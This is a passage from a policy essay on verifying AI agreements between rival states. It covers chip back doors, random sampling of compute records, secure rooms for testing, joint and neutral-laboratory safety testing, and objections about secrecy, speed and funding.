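Some of this suspicion was warranted. The lawmakers had shown a motive for putting trackers in chips, and Nvidia would have denied having a back door whether or not there was one. But lawmakers seldom demand a feature they believe is already there, so their calls were also weak evidence that the H20 lacked it. Nvidia could not have fully met the request for proof, since no document can show that a chip with billions of parts contains nothing hidden. According to research cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*,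 no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

Calling the rest an excess discount requires knowing whether the regulator would have asked the same of a chip from a neutral country. Ma (2025), in *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks*, reports that experts considered the summons normal by international standards, but a general policy of checking foreign chips would not show that Beijing treats them all alike. Strategy could also explain the summons, because Chinese companies such as Huawei design AI chips too and gain when buyers avoid Nvidia.

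A verifier would want the features that alarmed the regulator. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that stop working properly unless they receive regular permission, which would help to enforce an agreement, but the owner would see them as chips that a foreign power can turn off. If China were the host, it would worry that American chips might reveal or disable more than it had agreed to, which is the certification problem. If China were inspecting an American data center full of Nvidia chips, it would face the authentication problem, because the signed records would come from an American product. American officials would have the same two worries about Chinese chips.

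### What arms control can lend

The table lists the points where Borea would still have to trust one side when checking Aldia's claim, and what could reduce that dependence.

| Approach | What Borea has to trust | Who could mislead it | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The list of chips | Manufacturers, and Aldia for chips it already owned | Random checks of serial numbers |
| Oversight | Cameras and the seals on them | Their maker, and Aldia between visits | Joint design, and inspection of random copies |
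| Oversight | Run records and what employees say | Aldia | Recalculation, and private contact with inspectors |
| Proof | That Aldia recorded every run | Aldia | Power meters and network monitors |
| Proof | Computers that repeat the work | Their maker | Running the check on both sides' chips |
| Infrastructure | Meters and network equipment | Their maker, and Aldia, which controls the building | Open designs that both sides can check |
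| Infrastructure | Security features inside AI chips | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Separate, simpler devices |

Several of these remedies come from arms control, though some fit AI better than others.

Joint design worked for the plutonium instrument at Sarov, and Baker and colleagues recommend it for power sensors and network monitors. Both sides would use the same design, as simple as possible and open to inspection, and would dismantle a random sample of the devices. This suits equipment with a single job but is much less practical for an AI chip, which is far more complicated and whose designer treats the details as trade secrets. Arms-control engineers had trouble getting documents even for ordinary components.

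Baker and colleagues describe a room within a room for the computers that repeat calculations or run safety tests. Borea supplies and operates the computers in the inner room, so it can trust their results. Aldia controls the outer room, searches people as they leave and blocks radio signals, so it can let its model in without it being stolen. Only a short answer comes out, such as pass or fail. At Sarov the Americans could only watch a Russian machine on video, whereas here the verifier's own equipment would do the measuring, which removes most of the authentication problem. That equipment would never leave the room.

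Random selection may work even better for records than for instruments. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that if a host has misreported 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 of them at random would expose it 96% of the time, however many records there are. If a forbidden run took up a quarter of a data center's work and left false entries in a quarter of the records, 16 random checks would find at least one false entry 99% of the time. But sampling would miss a run that left no trace in the records, however many the verifier checked.

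Tests run by both sides would help most with the difficulty of drawing out a model's full ability, because a rival has a strong reason to look hard for danger. In the earlier example, a pass reported by Aldia raised Borea's confidence to 61% if there was a 50% chance that Aldia would report a pass regardless. If Borea's own testers also passed the model, Borea's confidence should rise to 88%, provided the two teams did not make the same mistakes. Borea's own test would justify 82% by itself.

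Aldia could guard against exaggerated findings by demanding a demonstration. If Borea's testers got the model to plan an attack on a computer network, they could do it again in front of Aldian staff. Nobody can demonstrate the absence of danger in the same way, so joint testing makes it much easier for the two sides to agree that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

Tests by neutral laboratories could borrow the OPCW's method of sending each laboratory a blank and a control along with the real sample. Testers could receive three coded models: the host's, one known to be harmless, and one trained to have the dangerous ability. If a laboratory judged all three harmless, that would show its test was too weak. The host's model would still have to stay in a secure room. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests on AI chips with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined,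 but those parties were already on good terms.

The nuclear test monitoring network shares raw data, which is harder to do with AI because the raw logs are full of secrets. But fingerprints of the logs reveal almost nothing by themselves, so both governments could hold identical lists of them. The governments might still disagree about what a record meant, as Washington and Beijing did about the tremors of June 2020, but neither could plausibly claim that someone had rewritten it.

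### Secrets, speed and neutral experts

Secrecy is the strongest objection. A state that stole a warhead design would still have to build the warhead, while one that stole a model could run it almost at once. The inner room partly meets this objection, because a host that releases only a yes or no can reveal very little. But a verifier who gets an unexpected "no" will want to know why, and each explanation reveals more. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day do the auditing, because operators can erase a system's memory afterward but not a human inspector's. The auditor's origin would then matter again, since a Chinese host might well suspect an American model of working for Washington.

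Governments may also fear that a list of their data centers would serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Another objection is that AI changes too fast for treaties. Developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a limit of 10²⁶ operations would gradually allow more dangerous models. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a particular ability forever. They see verification as a way to ensure that governments understand the newest systems and prepare defenses before others can copy those systems. The equipment would stay useful longer than the rules. A power meter works the same way whatever the chips are calculating, so negotiators could lower the limit without replacing the meters. Network monitors would need to be changed more often.

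Neutral experts are scarce because much of the knowledge needed to test the strongest models is inside American and Chinese companies. Baker and colleagues also note that a third party would take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence services, though hosts might trust its good faith more. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop technical capacity for verification together. If both rivals ran their own tests, neutral experts would have less to do and could concentrate on resolving disagreements.

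A final objection is that all this is too ambitious for now. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends treating AI risks as technical problems and sharing ways to test for them, such as protocols. This would be easier to agree on, and similar testing methods would help each side understand the other's reports, but they would not show whether a particular report was true.

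The two plans are compatible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly if governments later want to. The Sarov instrument took years of joint meetings, which suggests waiting for a crisis would leave too little time. IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures now. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) includes verification among the subjects rivals could research together.

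This work is short of both money and guidance on what to verify. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no attention in early 2025, and they cite grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on devices attached to chips. Amodo, which is building some of the equipment, says it needs governments and companies to tell it which claims they most want to check.
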